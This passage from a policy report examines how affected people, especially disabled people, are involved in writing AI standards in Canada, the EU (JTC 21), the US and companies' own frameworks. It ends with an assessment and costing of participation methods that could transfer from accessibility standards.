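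Most of the important duties did not change. The registry, the notices to disability organisations, the jointly agreed limits on harm and the human alternative were all in the draft, and most of them were in the earlier guide. As far as the documents show, public comments led to only minor changes, and the people who wrote the first draft had far more influence. The 16 disabled reviewers had suspected this when they asked for a role at the beginning.

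### Duties that are hard to test

W3C had left needs out of WCAG when it could not test whether a site met them. The Canadian committee instead concentrated on processes and intended outcomes. In its introduction to the standard, Accessibility Standards Canada accepts that precise, testable requirements best support compliance, but argues that disabled people's needs vary too much, and AI changes too quickly, for technical precision to work. It describes the standard as a framework for more detailed parts to follow.

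An inspector could quite easily check whether an organisation has a public registry and, from its payment records, whether it pays disabled testers. Other duties depend on judgement. An AI system must perform "comparably" for disabled people, but if it is right about 97 percent of other applicants and 94 percent of disabled ones, two inspectors could reasonably disagree about whether it complies. The requirement to set limits on harm together with disability organisations might settle the question, but it might also lead every bank and airline to set a different limit.

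An employer could complete the whole process, inviting disabled people to comment, paying them and recording what they said, and still buy the software they had warned about. The standard partly guards against this. Experts with no stake in the outcome must verify that a system meets the accessibility and equity criteria before an organisation buys it, and the organisation must stop using a system that no longer meets them. Both requirements depend on the experts being able to apply the criteria consistently.

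The Inclusive Design Research Centre has since tried to fill in some of the technical detail with its *Trust Meter Technical Specification*, which gives non-binding advice on systems that make decisions about people who differ from those in the training data. In the hiring example, software that recognised an unfamiliar kind of applicant could pass the application to a person instead of guessing. A companion standard on AI tools for creating content was planned, but in August 2025 Accessibility Standards Canada's *CAN-ASC-6.3 AI Authoring Tools* (2025) still listed its committee as "to be established".

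### A free and voluntary standard

Anyone can read the standard for free in English or French, and there are summaries in plain language and in two sign languages. This makes it much easier for a disabled person to find out what an organisation ought to have done, but they cannot force it to comply, because the standard is voluntary and Accessibility Standards Canada has no power to enforce it. Accessibility Standards Canada also tells organisations that they may use the standard "in whole or in part", so an employer could adopt the staff training and leave out the human alternative.

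The Canadian government could make the standard binding on sectors under federal control, such as banks, airlines and broadcasters. Accessibility Standards Canada can recommend a standard to the responsible minister, who may turn it into a regulation. Samuels advised employers in November 2025 to consider following the draft because this might happen soon. After publication, another law firm, Baker Botts, described the standard's duties as notably broad and specific in *Canada Releases Accessibility Standard for Artificial Intelligence*, but confirmed that no authority in Canada could enforce them.

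There is little evidence that organisations have adopted the AI standard, so it shows more about what disabled people and their allies will ask for than about what happens when organisations do it. Accessibility Standards Canada (2025) reported in slides from September 2025 that organisations across the country referred to its standards and guides in their accessibility plans. But that was before it published the AI standard, and a reference in a plan does not show that anyone changed a system. More useful evidence would be a public registry with real complaints in it, or an organisation that had stopped using a system because disabled people found it unfair.

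### The United States and Europe

American disability groups had a less secure role. In October 2023 President Biden's executive order on AI encouraged the U.S. Access Board to consult the public and give advice on AI, including systems that track people's eyes, gait or hand movements. The Board held hearings in 2024 and signed an agreement to work with two advocacy groups, the American Association of People with Disabilities and the Center for Democracy and Technology. President Trump rescinded the order on 20 January 2025, which ended the agreement. The Board's website gives the end date as February 2024, but the order was still in force then, so this must be a mistake, probably for February 2025.

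The Board's programme for 2026 and 2027 contains no design rule on AI. Disabled people had guaranteed seats on the Board, but its work on AI depended on an order that the next president could cancel with a signature. The Canadian committee worked under an act of parliament and finished its standard.

In Europe, disability organisations concentrated on the law. The European Commission's 2021 proposal for the AI Act left accessibility for disabled people to voluntary codes of conduct. The European Disability Forum, whose AI policy officer later sat on the Canadian committee, campaigned to make it a binding duty. The final act, adopted in 2024, requires providers of high-risk AI systems, such as those used in hiring or in assessing benefit claims, to meet the EU's accessibility requirements. It also bans systems that exploit a person's disability to distort their behaviour in ways likely to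 cause significant harm, but the 2021 proposal already contained a version of that ban.

The accessibility duty is enforceable, unlike anything in the Canadian standard, but it is narrower. It helps a blind applicant use the recruitment system but does not cover whether the system judges that applicant fairly. The act deals with discrimination through separate rules on data, risk and human oversight, and does not guarantee disabled people a role in applying them. Public bodies and some companies must assess a high-risk system's effect on fundamental rights before they use it, but only the act's non-binding preamble suggests that they could involve representatives of the people affected. The Canadian standard makes disabled people active participants in the equivalent assessment, if an organisation chooses to follow it.

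## Who writes AI safety standards now, and what keeps affected people out?

Joint Technical Committee 21 (JTC 21), which CEN and CENELEC set up in June 2021, is writing the harmonised standards for the EU's AI Act. Most suppliers of high-risk systems are likely to follow these standards because doing so gives their systems a presumption of conformity with the Act. A benefit claimant whose face is misread by the benefits office's software therefore has a stake in the standards.

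### JTC 21 and its timetable

JTC 21 has a strategy group and four groups that write standards, on subjects such as risk management, bias, human oversight and cybersecurity. The *Artificial Intelligence standardisation Inclusiveness Newsletter* (2025), which the European Trade Union Confederation helps to produce, reports that about 200 people from 22 European countries registered for JTC 21's November 2025 meeting in Copenhagen. Consumers, trade unions and small businesses had representatives there, as did the children's rights group 5Rights Foundation, Equinet and ForHumanity, which specialises in auditing AI. The newsletter's list of bodies includes no organisation of disabled people or of benefit claimants.

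In May 2023 the Commission requested the standards by April 2025. It later moved the deadline to August 2026, when the act's high-risk rules were due to take effect, according to slides from the Council of the EU. JTC 21 missed that date too for several of the main standards. The first standard written specifically for the act, on quality management, was adopted in July 2026 and took effect in October (Digital Policy Alert's *CEN/CENELEC standard on quality management system for EU AI Act regulatory purposes* (2026)). The risk management draft, CEN-CENELEC's *AI Risk Management* (2026), went out for public enquiry only in May 2026. So did the cybersecurity draft, which is due for publication in January 2027 (iTeh Standards' *prEN 18282*). A Luxembourg government list on Portail Qualité shows 18 published JTC 21 documents and 35 in development, though the act does not depend on all of them.

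The EU delayed the AI Act's rules for high-risk systems, partly because the standards were late. Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* (2026) reports that the amending regulation came out on 24 July. Stand-alone high-risk systems, such as software for hiring or for assessing benefit claims, now have until 2 December 2027 to comply, and those built into products have until 2 August 2028. According to Danish Standards' *Digital Omnibus for AI approved*, one reason for the delay was to give companies access to standards and guidelines before they had to comply. Job applicants and benefit claimants will therefore wait another 16 months for the act's protection.

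CEN and CENELEC have also shortened their procedure. According to *Update on CEN and CENELEC’s Decision to Accelerate the Development of Standards* (2025), JTC 21 can skip the final vote if countries approve a draft at the enquiry stage, and will then deal with any comments in the next version of the standard. CEN and CENELEC call this exceptional and temporary, and point out that the enquiry remains open to everyone. But most outsiders see a draft only during the enquiry. If a claimants' group finds a serious fault in the draft and the countries approve it anyway, the fault will stay in the first edition.

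### Counting the members

In January 2025 Corporate Europe Observatory, a group that campaigns against corporate lobbying, published a count of JTC 21's members. According to Kroet's *Big tech too influential over AI standards, warns report*, 54 of the 143 members represented companies and 24 represented consultancies, together making up 55 percent. Microsoft and IBM had four members each, Google at least three and Amazon two. Civil society had 9 percent, or about 13 people. The group also found that corporate interests supplied 56 percent of the experts on the national AI committee in France, 50 percent in Britain and 58 percent in the Netherlands.

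Nobody can check this count against an official list. The European Commission told the EU's ombudswoman in February 2026 that JTC 21's internal platform shows only which national body appointed each expert, not who employs them. The campaigners therefore had to work out members' affiliations themselves. Consultants are also hard to classify without knowing their clients.

In its first response, the Commission did not dispute the figures. It said it would check the finished standards against the act, and that governments and the European Parliament could object to them. A year later it cited a survey by JTC 21's own task group on inclusiveness, which found that civil society organisations, public authorities, academics and "independents" made up more than half of the experts.

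Both results could be true, though they seem to conflict. If the 24 consultants in the campaigners' count had described themselves as independents, the corporate share would have fallen from 55 to 38 percent. The survey also had a different base of 195 eligible participants, not all of whom answered, and ETUC's *AI standardisation Inclusiveness Newsletter* (2026) cautions that the sample may not be representative. The Commission's summary combines civil society with professors and officials in one total, so it does not contradict the 9 percent figure. Neither count shows how many members had been affected by a high-risk system.

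### Why few outsiders take part

The Ada Lovelace Institute asked people who worked on AI standards, and civil society groups that mostly did not, what kept others out. Its 2023 findings come from a small number of interviews and a workshop, partly because the names of JTC 21's experts are generally not public. The author had a personal interest in the subject, as a member of the trade union confederation's AI taskforce who had once applied, with a student group, for liaison status and been refused. But the people working on standards and the civil society groups largely agreed about the obstacles.

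The largest obstacle was time. Philippe Saint-Aubin, who represented the trade unions, estimated that each standard took two to ten hours a month for up to five years. At that rate, following all 35 documents JTC 21 now has in development would take 70 to 350 hours a month, and the higher figure is more than two full-time jobs. Participants also have to attend nearly every meeting, or the others stop taking them seriously. Some national consumer groups missed so many meetings that they lost their good standing under the rules, and their contributions were disregarded. Of the organisations surveyed that had relevant expertise but took no part, none was certain it could spare the time.

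Mary Towers of Britain's Trades Union Congress found the process "distant" and its jargon "a real barrier". A newcomer who missed one meeting could be unable to follow the next. Many groups never took part. Chiara Giovannini of ANEC, the consumer body, asked a coalition of 15 AI policy organisations how to reword some vague legal requirements, but none replied. These organisations employed people to follow AI policy, so a tenants' association or a patients' group is even less likely to respond.

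Those who stayed were usually outnumbered. Giovannini described a standard on the colour contrast of lift buttons, drafted mainly by representatives of Europe's five dominant lift manufacturers. They chose a contrast too low for people with visual impairments, and the Commission refused to cite the standard because it failed the accessibility requirements. In a committee on the surface temperature of household appliances, manufacturers preferred the existing limits even though ANEC had gathered evidence from burns hospitals that those limits were unsafe. Giovannini thought the manufacturers wanted to avoid the cost of thicker or different materials. Both accounts are one side's recollections, but the Commission's refusal supports the one about lifts.

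Civil society had little direct effect on the wording. Saint-Aubin's suggestions on a 60-page standard ended up in only one footnote, and ANEC worked on another standard for six years and changed one line. David Filip, who led an international working group on trustworthy AI, said that even engineers from industry were lucky to see one to three lines of their own in a finished text. By that measure, consumers and trade unions did only somewhat worse than industry engineers.

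They had more influence on what the committees discussed. Filip credited Saint-Aubin with shaping the group's work plan. Ansgar Koene, who chaired an American-based group on algorithmic bias, said members without a computing background had prompted it to add annexes on cultural differences and the law. Koene also thought lived experience could be civil society's most valuable contribution. Adam Leon Smith, another JTC 21 expert, wanted people with relevant knowledge, such as an expert on homelessness for a standard on banking.

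### Decisions left to companies

Even if a claimant won a seat on JTC 21, the committee might not be deciding how many wrongful refusals are acceptable. Koene told the Ada Lovelace Institute that the experts "dance around" phrases such as "appropriate level of accuracy" because they feel they have no right to settle such a sensitive question. He expected the standards to specify what a company should consider and record, without setting thresholds.

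James Davenport, who represented Britain's standards body, gave the example of software that shortlists job applicants. The law does not specify whether the shortlist should have equal numbers of men and women or match the proportions among the applicants. A program has to follow one rule or the other, and Davenport thought it unreasonable for politicians to expect engineers to make a choice that the politicians had avoided.

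If neither parliament nor the committee sets the threshold, the supplier of the face-matching software does. Under a standard of this kind, the supplier would also document the software's error rates and explain why it considered them appropriate. Sebastian Hallensleben, then JTC 21's chair, accepted in Corporate Europe Observatory's report that standards focused on process make it harder to enforce an outcome. He said a system could carry the CE mark, the manufacturer's declaration that a product meets EU law, and still be biased.

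The draft standard on bias raises a similar problem. According to the newsletter, the bias it covers includes bias that is "unwanted by the AI Provider and AI Deployer" under their own specification of the system. An employer might not object to software that rejects people who type slowly. The applicants who would object have no part in writing the specification.

The Commission has pushed for more precision. In February 2025 about a dozen officials reviewed all the drafts and found problems, including with the level of detail. Their checklist criteria include reproducible tests and wording that leaves no room for arbitrary choices. The criteria also favour requirements on the product over requirements on the company's competence or resources. This should produce standards that inspectors can enforce, but the preference for product requirements would not suit many of the duties in the Canadian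 AI standard, such as paying disabled people to test a system, because those duties apply to the organisation.

### Attempts to widen the committee

EU law already gives some outsiders a place in writing standards. The 2012 regulation on standardisation provides for four EU-funded organisations, known as Annex III organisations, to represent consumers (ANEC), workers (ETUC), environmental interests (ECOS) and small firms (Small Business Standards). They can join any CEN or CENELEC committee as observers and any working group as experts. They can also file a formal opinion on a draft, which countries see while they vote, but the opinion does not affect the result (CEN-CENELEC's *Annex III Organizations* (2026)). In the same slides, ETUC calls this right "nice to have" but says it has little force. To influence the votes, ETUC would need an expert in each of the 34 member countries, and it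 doesn't have that many.

According to the Commission, the yearly EU grants average €1.65 million for Small Business Standards, €1.37 million for ANEC, €833,000 for ECOS and €366,000 for ETUC. These sums cover every subject, not only AI. ETUC has fewer than four full-time staff and about 15 experts for standards work that ranges from hairdressers' gloves to wind turbines. It describes standardisation as "pay to play". Unlike a manufacturer, a trade union can't recover the cost of taking part by selling products.

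Small Business Standards, the best-funded of the four Annex III organisations, represents businesses, some of which develop AI themselves. It also leads the JTC 21 group writing the standards on risk management and quality management. No Annex III organisation specifically represents disabled people, patients, migrants or benefit claimants, and a new one would be hard to establish. To qualify, an organisation needs mandates from bodies in at least two-thirds of EU countries, and none of the organisations at the Ada Lovelace Institute's workshop had them. The institute pointed out that environmental groups currently have a stronger claim to a place than students do, even when the standard concerns AI in schools. It proposed adding categories to the law to match the rights that AI affects.

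JTC 21 itself created an inclusiveness task group in January 2023, on the initiative of ETUC and Small Business Standards. CEN-CENELEC's *INCLUSIVENESS as a common objective in AI standardization* says that the group aims to ensure that everyone with an interest can take part effectively and have their concerns properly considered. The group meets monthly, proposes ways of measuring inclusiveness and publishes a newsletter, which had about 500 subscribers by early 2026. In April 2025 it helped to run a workshop at which the editors of the risk management standard explained their draft to civil society organisations (ETUC's June 2025 newsletter). This was about a year before the public enquiry, early enough for comments to affect the text, but the workshop was by invitation only. The group can make recommendations to JTC 21, but it controls no seats or votes.

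To train more people, ANEC set up a task force in early 2025 of nine consumer experts from eight countries, including Bulgaria, Cyprus and Greece, according to its *Ongoing and past projects*. The European AI & Society Fund, a charitable fund, paid for it. The members learned how AI standards work, met Commission officials and prepared to join their national committees. ANEC later produced a checklist on fundamental rights for civil society groups to use when commenting on drafts. The plan was sensible because national committees decide the votes, but nine people are very few for 34 countries. The members were also consumer professionals, who may know no more than the engineers about living on a disability benefit.

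BEUC, the federation of European consumer organisations, ran an earlier project with ANEC from 2022 to 2024. They wanted a better balance between industry and civil society experts, and encouraged other groups to join national committees, work through ANEC or apply for liaison status. They also explained how to seek funding from ministries, foundations and EU programmes, and advised that many groups would have to hire a technical expert to speak for them.

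More organisations now have access to JTC 21. In 2023 the Ada Lovelace Institute's interviewees could name only one liaison organisation, ForHumanity. By late 2025 there were 17 partner and liaison organisations, according to Adam Leon Smith's *prEN 18286, Artificial Intelligence*. But not all of them represent the public. The Big Data Value Association, for instance, was among the liaisons that reported to JTC 21's May 2025 meeting.

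### The complaint about secrecy

People outside JTC 21 also struggle to find out what it is doing. CEN and CENELEC share working documents only with the bodies that take part, and under their code of conduct, experts may not reveal other participants' identity or affiliation without consent. In July 2025 Corporate Europe Observatory complained to the European Ombudsman, who investigates maladministration in EU institutions. It asked for experts' affiliations, consultants' clients, minutes and working documents to be published.

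The campaigners' legal argument relied on two rulings by the EU's Court of Justice, which held in 2016 that harmonised standards form part of EU law and in 2024 that the public has an overriding interest in reading them. The campaigners inferred that the drafting should be open too, as it is supposed to be for other law. The Commission answered that a standard has no legal effect until the Commission cites it, so drafts and minutes are not law. It added that releasing them would harm the commercial interests of CEN and CENELEC, whose members sell standards.

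The Commission also rejected the campaigners' suggestion that JTC 21 follow the rules for the Commission's own expert groups. Those experts must declare that they have no conflict of interest, which would exclude anyone who works for an AI provider. That is a good reason not to adopt all the rules, but it doesn't justify keeping affiliations secret, because naming an expert's employer excludes nobody. On disclosure, the Commission said only that someone would have to assess the effect on the standards bodies' business model.

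CEN and CENELEC said they had done more to inform the public about AI standards than was customary for other standards, and cited the newsletter, a website and a LinkedIn group. Outsiders can learn from these which drafts are coming and when, but not who argued for what.

In April 2026 the ombudswoman, Teresa Anjinho, wrote that the court had not yet decided whether the public interest extended to minutes and lists of participants (European Ombudsman's *Meeting concerning how the European Commission ensures transparency, inclusiveness and accountability* (2026)). She closed the case on 25 November and found no maladministration (European Ombudsman's *How the European Commission ensures transparency and accountability* (2026)). She credited the Commission with reviewing the substance of the standards and working to involve civil society, and encouraged it to use its means to make the standards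 bodies more open. An ombudsman's suggestions do not bind the Commission, so the working documents remain confidential for now.

### Should the Commission write the rules itself?

Karen Yeung, a law professor, and Patricia Shaw, who represented Equinet on JTC 21, want to take the most contested standards away from the committee. They set out a "twin track" in the University of Birmingham's *European technical standard-setting process open to influence by industry players, experts warn*. Standards bodies would continue to make products compatible and set minimum levels of health and safety, which they do well. Where a provider's interests conflict with other people's, or the subject is politically disputed, the Commission would preside over the drafting of "common specifications". The AI Act already allows these, and they carry the same presumption of conformity as a harmonised standard.

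Under this plan, a standards body could write the method for measuring the face-matching software's errors, while the Commission would lead the work on how many wrongful refusals to allow. This answers Davenport's complaint, because a public authority would make the political choice. But the two parts are not always easy to separate. For example, choosing between one overall error rate and a rate for each group is both a measurement decision and a political one. Yeung and Shaw accept that someone still has to work out the criteria for choosing a track.

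Commission-led drafting would not automatically give affected people a role either. Yeung and Shaw call for an open and participatory process, but officials could write a specification after hearing mainly from companies. In February 2026, the Commission said it had no plans for common specifications. It preferred to issue guidance where standards were late, and would reconsider if the finished standards proved inadequate.

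The Commission defends the present system by arguing that turning law into technical specifications takes engineers who know the industry. Companies are also the main users of the standards, and a requirement they cannot apply protects nobody. Commission officials told the Copenhagen meeting that a shortage of technical expertise had largely caused the delays. If they are right, replacing engineers with campaigners would make the delays worse.

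Committees can add people without replacing engineers, though, and there is little evidence that civil society slowed JTC 21 down. Filip found that a more inclusive group took longer to agree, but thought the result was worth the time, partly because groups left out at the start may object later. The risk management draft alone attracted more than 400 requests to reconsider earlier decisions, in a committee where civil society had perhaps one member in ten. Speed matters to affected people because the high-risk rules don't protect them until those rules apply. They would lose less from being invited early to help frame a draft than from a long dispute at the end. The shortened procedure offers them neither an early invitation nor room for a long dispute.

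Trade unions sometimes want to keep a subject out of standards. ETUC objects to international standards on matters such as performance management, which unions and employers normally negotiate. An EU advisory body that includes both agrees that standards must not interfere with working conditions or collective bargaining (EESC's *A strategic standardisation for a stronger Single Market*). A union that can already bargain with the employer could have less influence on a standards committee.

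### The code for general-purpose AI

The EU used a different method for general-purpose models, the kind behind chatbots. Its AI Office appointed 13 independent experts to chair the drafting of a code of practice, and nearly 1,000 people and organisations signed up to take part, including companies, academics, copyright holders and civil society groups. The work began in September 2024, and the finished code appeared in July 2025 after three public drafts. JTC 21 took more than three years from the Commission's request to its first standard for the act. The code shows that a process can include many participants and still be quick, though the comparison is rough because a standard needs the agreement of many countries and the code did not.

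The 1,000 participants answered surveys, attended large online meetings and commented on drafts, but the chairs decided what to write. This puts most participants on the consultation rung of Arnstein's ladder. Companies that develop the models also had separate workshops with the chairs. Applicants had to come from a relevant organisation or be independent experts, so people who had been harmed by a model but met neither condition had no obvious way to take part.

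The code's chapter on safety and security applies only to the most capable models and concerns severe risks, such as help with making biological weapons or loss of control over a system. AI safety researchers therefore had an unusually large role in it compared with their role in JTC 21. They come from outside the companies but don't represent the people at risk.

### International and American standards

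Europe's JTC 21 adopts many texts from the international committee on AI, ISO/IEC JTC 1/SC 42. Most of the 11 documents that JTC 21 had published by May 2025 came from ISO and IEC. The four EU-funded organisations have no automatic right to join ISO and IEC committees, so a consumer or trade union expert may first see a text when Europe is about to adopt it. ANEC advises civil society groups to join through their national standards body, which can give them access to both European and international work in their own language. IEEE, an engineers' association that also writes AI standards, accepts organisations directly as members.

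The Commission found that ISO/IEC 42001, the management standard for organisations that use AI, could not serve as the AI Act's standard on quality management, partly because the two define "risk" differently. ISO's management standards generally define it as the effect of uncertainty on an organisation's objectives, while the act defines it by the probability and severity of harm. Wrongly refusing a claim harms the claimant, but it may do little damage to the objectives of the office or its supplier.

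In the United States, the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) published its voluntary AI Risk Management Framework in January 2023. Anyone could comment on the drafts or attend the workshops without paying a fee or belonging to a national delegation. But NIST made the final decisions, and unlike the U.S. Access Board, it has no seats reserved by law for the people its guidance affects. In 2024 it also set up a consortium on AI safety with more than 200 members. Members had to be organisations that could contribute expertise and sign a research agreement, which again left out people without an organisation.

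In 2025 NIST began a trial of "zero drafts", in which it gathers suggestions from the public, writes a preliminary text and passes it to a private standards body to develop. This gives outsiders a promising way to take part, because most of the final Canadian AI standard was already in its first draft. But the private committee may rewrite the text, and contributors to the zero draft have no right to take part in the committee's work.

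### Companies' own safety frameworks

Affected people have the smallest role in the frameworks that AI developers write for themselves. Under the version of OpenAI's Preparedness Framework published in April 2025, an internal advisory group assessed severe risks and made recommendations, and the company's leaders decided. Under the May 2025 version of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, the board decided on changes in consultation with a trust that appoints some of the directors. Both companies also committed to consulting outside experts on some questions. Neither document gave a vote, or a right to be consulted, to people whom a model might harm.

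The companies have a practical reason for this. The disasters these frameworks address could hurt almost anyone, so no particular group has an obvious claim to take part. That reason does not apply to harms to identifiable people, such as workers under automated surveillance, but the frameworks mostly leave those harms to other policies.

In 2023 Anthropic worked with the Collective Intelligence Project, a non-profit, to have about 1,000 Americans propose and vote on principles for a chatbot's behaviour, and then trained an experimental model on the results. The organisers chose participants to resemble the US population, not because AI had affected them in any particular way. The participants had no say over which risks should stop Anthropic from releasing a model.

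## Which methods from accessibility standards would transfer to AI?

Legislators, standards bodies and disabled people's organisations have used nine main methods to involve disabled people in writing accessibility standards. An AI committee could adopt three of them by changing its rules, and another three if someone paid for them. The other three are a legal duty to consult, reserved seats, and representatives whom the affected people choose themselves. These give affected people the most power, but they work well only when those people have an organisation.

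| Method | AI equivalent | Does it transfer? | What it needs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Free, plain-language texts | Free drafts with a summary of who could be harmed | As it stands | A rule change |
| Published reasons for rejecting comments | A public log of comments and decisions | As it stands | A rule change |
| Scheduled revision | Fixed review dates, and earlier reviews when complaints build up | With changes | A rule change |
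| Pay and accommodations | Fees, prepaid travel, childcare and interpreters | As it stands | Money |
| Training and mentoring | Short courses on standards and error rates, and a technical adviser | With changes | Money |
| Testing with affected people | Tests with groups a system may serve badly, and checks on real decisions | With changes, but not for catastrophic risks | Money |
| Legal duty to consult | A condition in the European Commission's request for a standard | With changes | An organised group |
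| Reserved seats or a majority | Seats for people affected by one use of AI | Seats with changes; a majority not at all for general AI standards | An organised group |
| Representatives chosen by the group | Nominees from trade unions or patients' groups | As it stands where an organisation exists, otherwise not at all | An organised group |

### What keeps newcomers out of committees

The Inclusive Design Research Centre, which drafted the Canadian AI standard, has also studied why disabled people stay out of standards committees or give up on them. Its review for Accessibility Standards Canada included three online sessions with 16 disabled people in January and February 2024 (Watkins, *Co-Design Research One*).

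The Inclusive Design Research Centre recruited through its mailing list and disability organisations, and chose people with a range of disabilities, languages, cultures and ages. In the first session, an employee of Accessibility Standards Canada explained how it writes standards and answered questions. In the second, small groups played a cooperative board game in which each player took the role of a researcher, an industry expert, a policymaker or an expert with lived experience. Players moved a standard through ten stages, collecting tokens for progress. They could lose tokens when something went wrong and earn them back by learning from feedback. In the third session, they rewrote the rules of the game. They could change who took part and what happened at each stage, but not the stages themselves, because accreditation rules fix those.

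The researchers paid the participants and surveyed them about what they would change. One participant thought that when committee members disagree, the people most affected should decide. Another wanted committees to tell the public about members' concerns with a draft. The centre combined these answers with a review of other standards bodies' practices and conversations with committee chairs, and made sixteen recommendations under four themes:

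- **Education and communication:** teach disabled people how to take part in standards work, write learning material for each audience, make standards understandable, and publicise them in accessible ways.
- **Representation:** keep widening the range of people involved, be open about how and why, announce the public comment stage broadly, and let people contribute before it.
- **Support:** train new members flexibly, ask each member which accommodations they need, treat disabled people as technical experts, pause regularly to review how the process is going, involve the public more often, and publish minutes and the reasons for decisions.
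- **Decision-making:** look for solutions that help people at the margins and others too, as a curb ramp helps someone with a pushchair, and invite outsiders into the informal discussions where members settle many details.

None of the sixteen recommendations sets a number of seats or votes, and a committee could claim that it already follows most of them. The participants were volunteers willing to play a game online. The centre did not test whether its recommendations improve a committee, so the review is better evidence of what discourages newcomers than of what would keep them.

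A later project held three more sessions, each with 11 deaf and disabled people aged 20 to 70, according to the Floe Project's *Improving the Standards Development Process*. The results went into the guidelines for standards bodies introduced in the Inclusive Design Research Centre's *Building standards for everyone, with everyone*. Four of the obstacles described in the guidelines would also affect people outside the disability movement.

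A benefit claimant or warehouse worker on an AI standards committee would face four barriers that disabled people face on accessibility committees. Committees usually write standards behind closed doors, and outsiders can't join even temporarily. The work often takes members more time than they expected, and those from under-represented groups have to speak for their group as well as do the technical work. Most of the work is unpaid, and the Inclusive Design Research Centre's *Lack of financial support or payment* points out that many disabled people have no employer to support them or pay membership fees. People also become less willing to answer when committees keep consulting them but change nothing, which the centre calls consultation fatigue.

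### Methods that need only a rule change

Anyone can read the Canadian AI standard for free, and its summaries help people who could not follow the full text. In Europe, the public can already read harmonised standards that have become part of EU law, but the European Commission argues that this right does not extend to drafts, which outsiders need if they want to change a standard. A good summary of the imaginary face-matching standard would take two sentences: "The software may wrongly refuse up to 3 percent of genuine claimants. Nobody has to check whether those refusals fall mostly on one group." A claimant who read only this summary could object to what the standard allows.

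The main obstacle to making standards free is that the members of CEN and CENELEC earn income by selling them. Accessibility Standards Canada, a government body, planned to spend about 21.3 million Canadian dollars on all its work in 2025–26 (Accessibility Standards Canada, 2025). European standards bodies would need another source of income to replace their lost sales.

Publishing the reasons for rejecting comments would help with consultation fatigue. W3C recorded its replies to comments on WCAG 2.0, so outsiders can still see why it refused to require plain language. The Inclusive Design Research Centre advises committees to say in advance what they can and cannot change, and to explain afterwards why they did not use a suggestion. It reports that Britain's standards body tells disability organisations how their feedback affected the final text, and that Finland's writes plain-language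 summaries of feedback.

JTC 21 could publish a similar log. Its risk management draft received more than 400 requests to reconsider earlier decisions. At 15 minutes each, writing the explanations would take about 100 hours. JTC 21 could also accept anonymous comments, as the Inclusive Design Research Centre recommends, so that workers could criticise surveillance software without their employers finding out. The committee could still reject every comment, but anyone reading the log could see when its reasons were weak.

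Scheduled revision corrects mistakes and keeps a standard up to date. Without it, requirements can go unchanged for decades, as the US rules for rail vehicles have since 1991. AI standards need revision sooner because AI systems change faster. A fixed revision date is also more important under JTC 21's shortened procedure, which can postpone comments on a draft to the next version.

Besides a date, the committee needs evidence of how the standard has worked in practice. The Inclusive Design Research Centre lists the lack of a way to track a standard's effects as a barrier, and recommends measuring those effects with the communities affected. The public complaint registries in the Canadian AI standard could supply some of this evidence. For instance, a committee might agree to reopen the limit on wrongful refusals if complaints passed a certain number.

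However, frequent revision may let a standard drift towards what companies want, because they can send staff to every round while volunteers get tired. Committees could reduce this risk by reopening a clause only when complaints or new research give reason to doubt it.

### Methods that need money

Paying committee members allows people to take part who have no employer to fund them. Accessibility Standards Canada pays disabled members who aren't paid by an organisation, and Germany's standards body has begun a trial of stipends and free membership, according to the Inclusive Design Research Centre. Kenya's standards body often pays participants in advance, through local partners, so that they don't have to wait for a refund. Advance payment would suit a benefit claimant on an AI standards committee, who may not be able to buy a plane ticket and wait two months to be repaid. The committee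 would also have to check that its fee did not reduce the claimant's benefits.

One paid seat on JTC 21 might cost about €15,000 a year. This figure is illustrative. The hours come from published sources, but the hourly fee and travel costs are assumptions.

| Item | Calculation | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Work on two standards | 2 standards × 6 hours a month × 12 months | 144 hours |
| Full committee meetings | 3 meetings × 4 days × 7 hours | 84 hours |
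| Fee | 228 hours × €50 | €11,400 |
| Travel | 3 meetings × €1,200 | €3,600 |
| Total | | €15,000 |

Six hours a month is the midpoint of the two to ten hours per standard that a trade union representative gave the Ada Lovelace Institute. JTC 21's Copenhagen meeting in November 2025 lasted four days, according to ETUC. It was the committee's thirteenth since June 2021, or about three a year. The seven-hour day comes from the timetable for the opening plenary of the October 2024 meeting of ISO/IEC JTC 1/SC 42, the international AI committee.

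The seat would cost €10,200 at the low end of the trade unionist's range and €19,800 at the high end. If that range already includes the full meetings, these figures are about €4,200 too high. Accommodations could add a lot to the cost. Two sign language interpreters at an assumed €60 an hour each would cost about €10,000 for the full meetings alone.

Ten seats without interpreters would cost €150,000 a year, about two-fifths of the average EU grant to ETUC for all its standards work. But only countries vote on JTC 21's drafts, so the money might achieve more if it funded people on the national mirror committees. Paying one person in each of the 34 countries for 144 hours a year would cost about €245,000. That is probably small compared with what companies spend on complying with a standard, so cost is not a convincing reason to leave affected people out.

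Training helps new members cope with jargon and an unexpectedly heavy workload. After three sessions, the 2024 participants could criticise the standards process, though drafting a technical clause is harder. The Inclusive Design Research Centre also recommends regular check-ins at which someone helps new members decide what to read first. Members of an AI committee would also need to understand error rates, which they could follow without statistical training if the rates were given as counts, such as "60 of these 200 people were refused". They would still need a technical adviser to turn their objections into wording that an inspector could apply.

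ANEC has trained nine consumer experts for this work, but they already had professional experience, and someone without it would need longer. Two people could share a seat, with one concentrating on drafting while the other kept in touch with the people they represented.

Testing with affected people finds problems that a standard's writers missed. It worked well for websites because a blind person who cannot buy a ticket knows immediately that something is wrong. The same kind of test can show whether someone can use an AI system, but not always whether its decisions are fair, because a rejected job applicant, for example, usually can't tell whether the software made a mistake.

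The benefits office's face-matching software is easier to test, because genuine claimants know who they are. But if it wrongly refuses 3 percent of them, ten randomly chosen claimants have a 74 percent chance of all getting through, and only an 18 percent chance of including anyone from the group whose faces it reads badly. If all ten came from that group, which has a refusal rate of 30 percent, the chance of at least one refusal would be 97 percent. A small test can therefore reveal a lot if the office recruits from that group, but is close to useless otherwise.

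For hiring software, testing would have to be combined with an analysis of many real decisions. Paid testing also needs safeguards against coercion. The PIRL Project's *Guidelines for Compensation and Reimbursement in Disability Inclusive Research* (2023) grew partly out of discussions about how to avoid coercing participants. A claimant might think that refusing to test the benefits office's software would put their benefits at risk, so an independent organisation should recruit the testers.

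This method does not transfer to catastrophic risks. Nobody can ask future victims to try a model that might help someone make a biological weapon, so specialists have to test for that ability.

### Methods that need an organised group

The UN convention's duty to consult keeps governments from forgetting disabled people or inviting them at the last minute. The duty depends on "representative organizations", which tell a ministry whom to consult and can complain if it consults nobody.

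The European Commission's request for AI standards already requires CEN and CENELEC to report every six months on how they have helped small firms and "societal stakeholders" to take part. A future request could go further and require JTC 21 to consult affected people before it settled specific questions, such as whether a limit on errors should apply to each group separately. The Commission could then refuse to cite a standard if JTC 21 had not consulted them.

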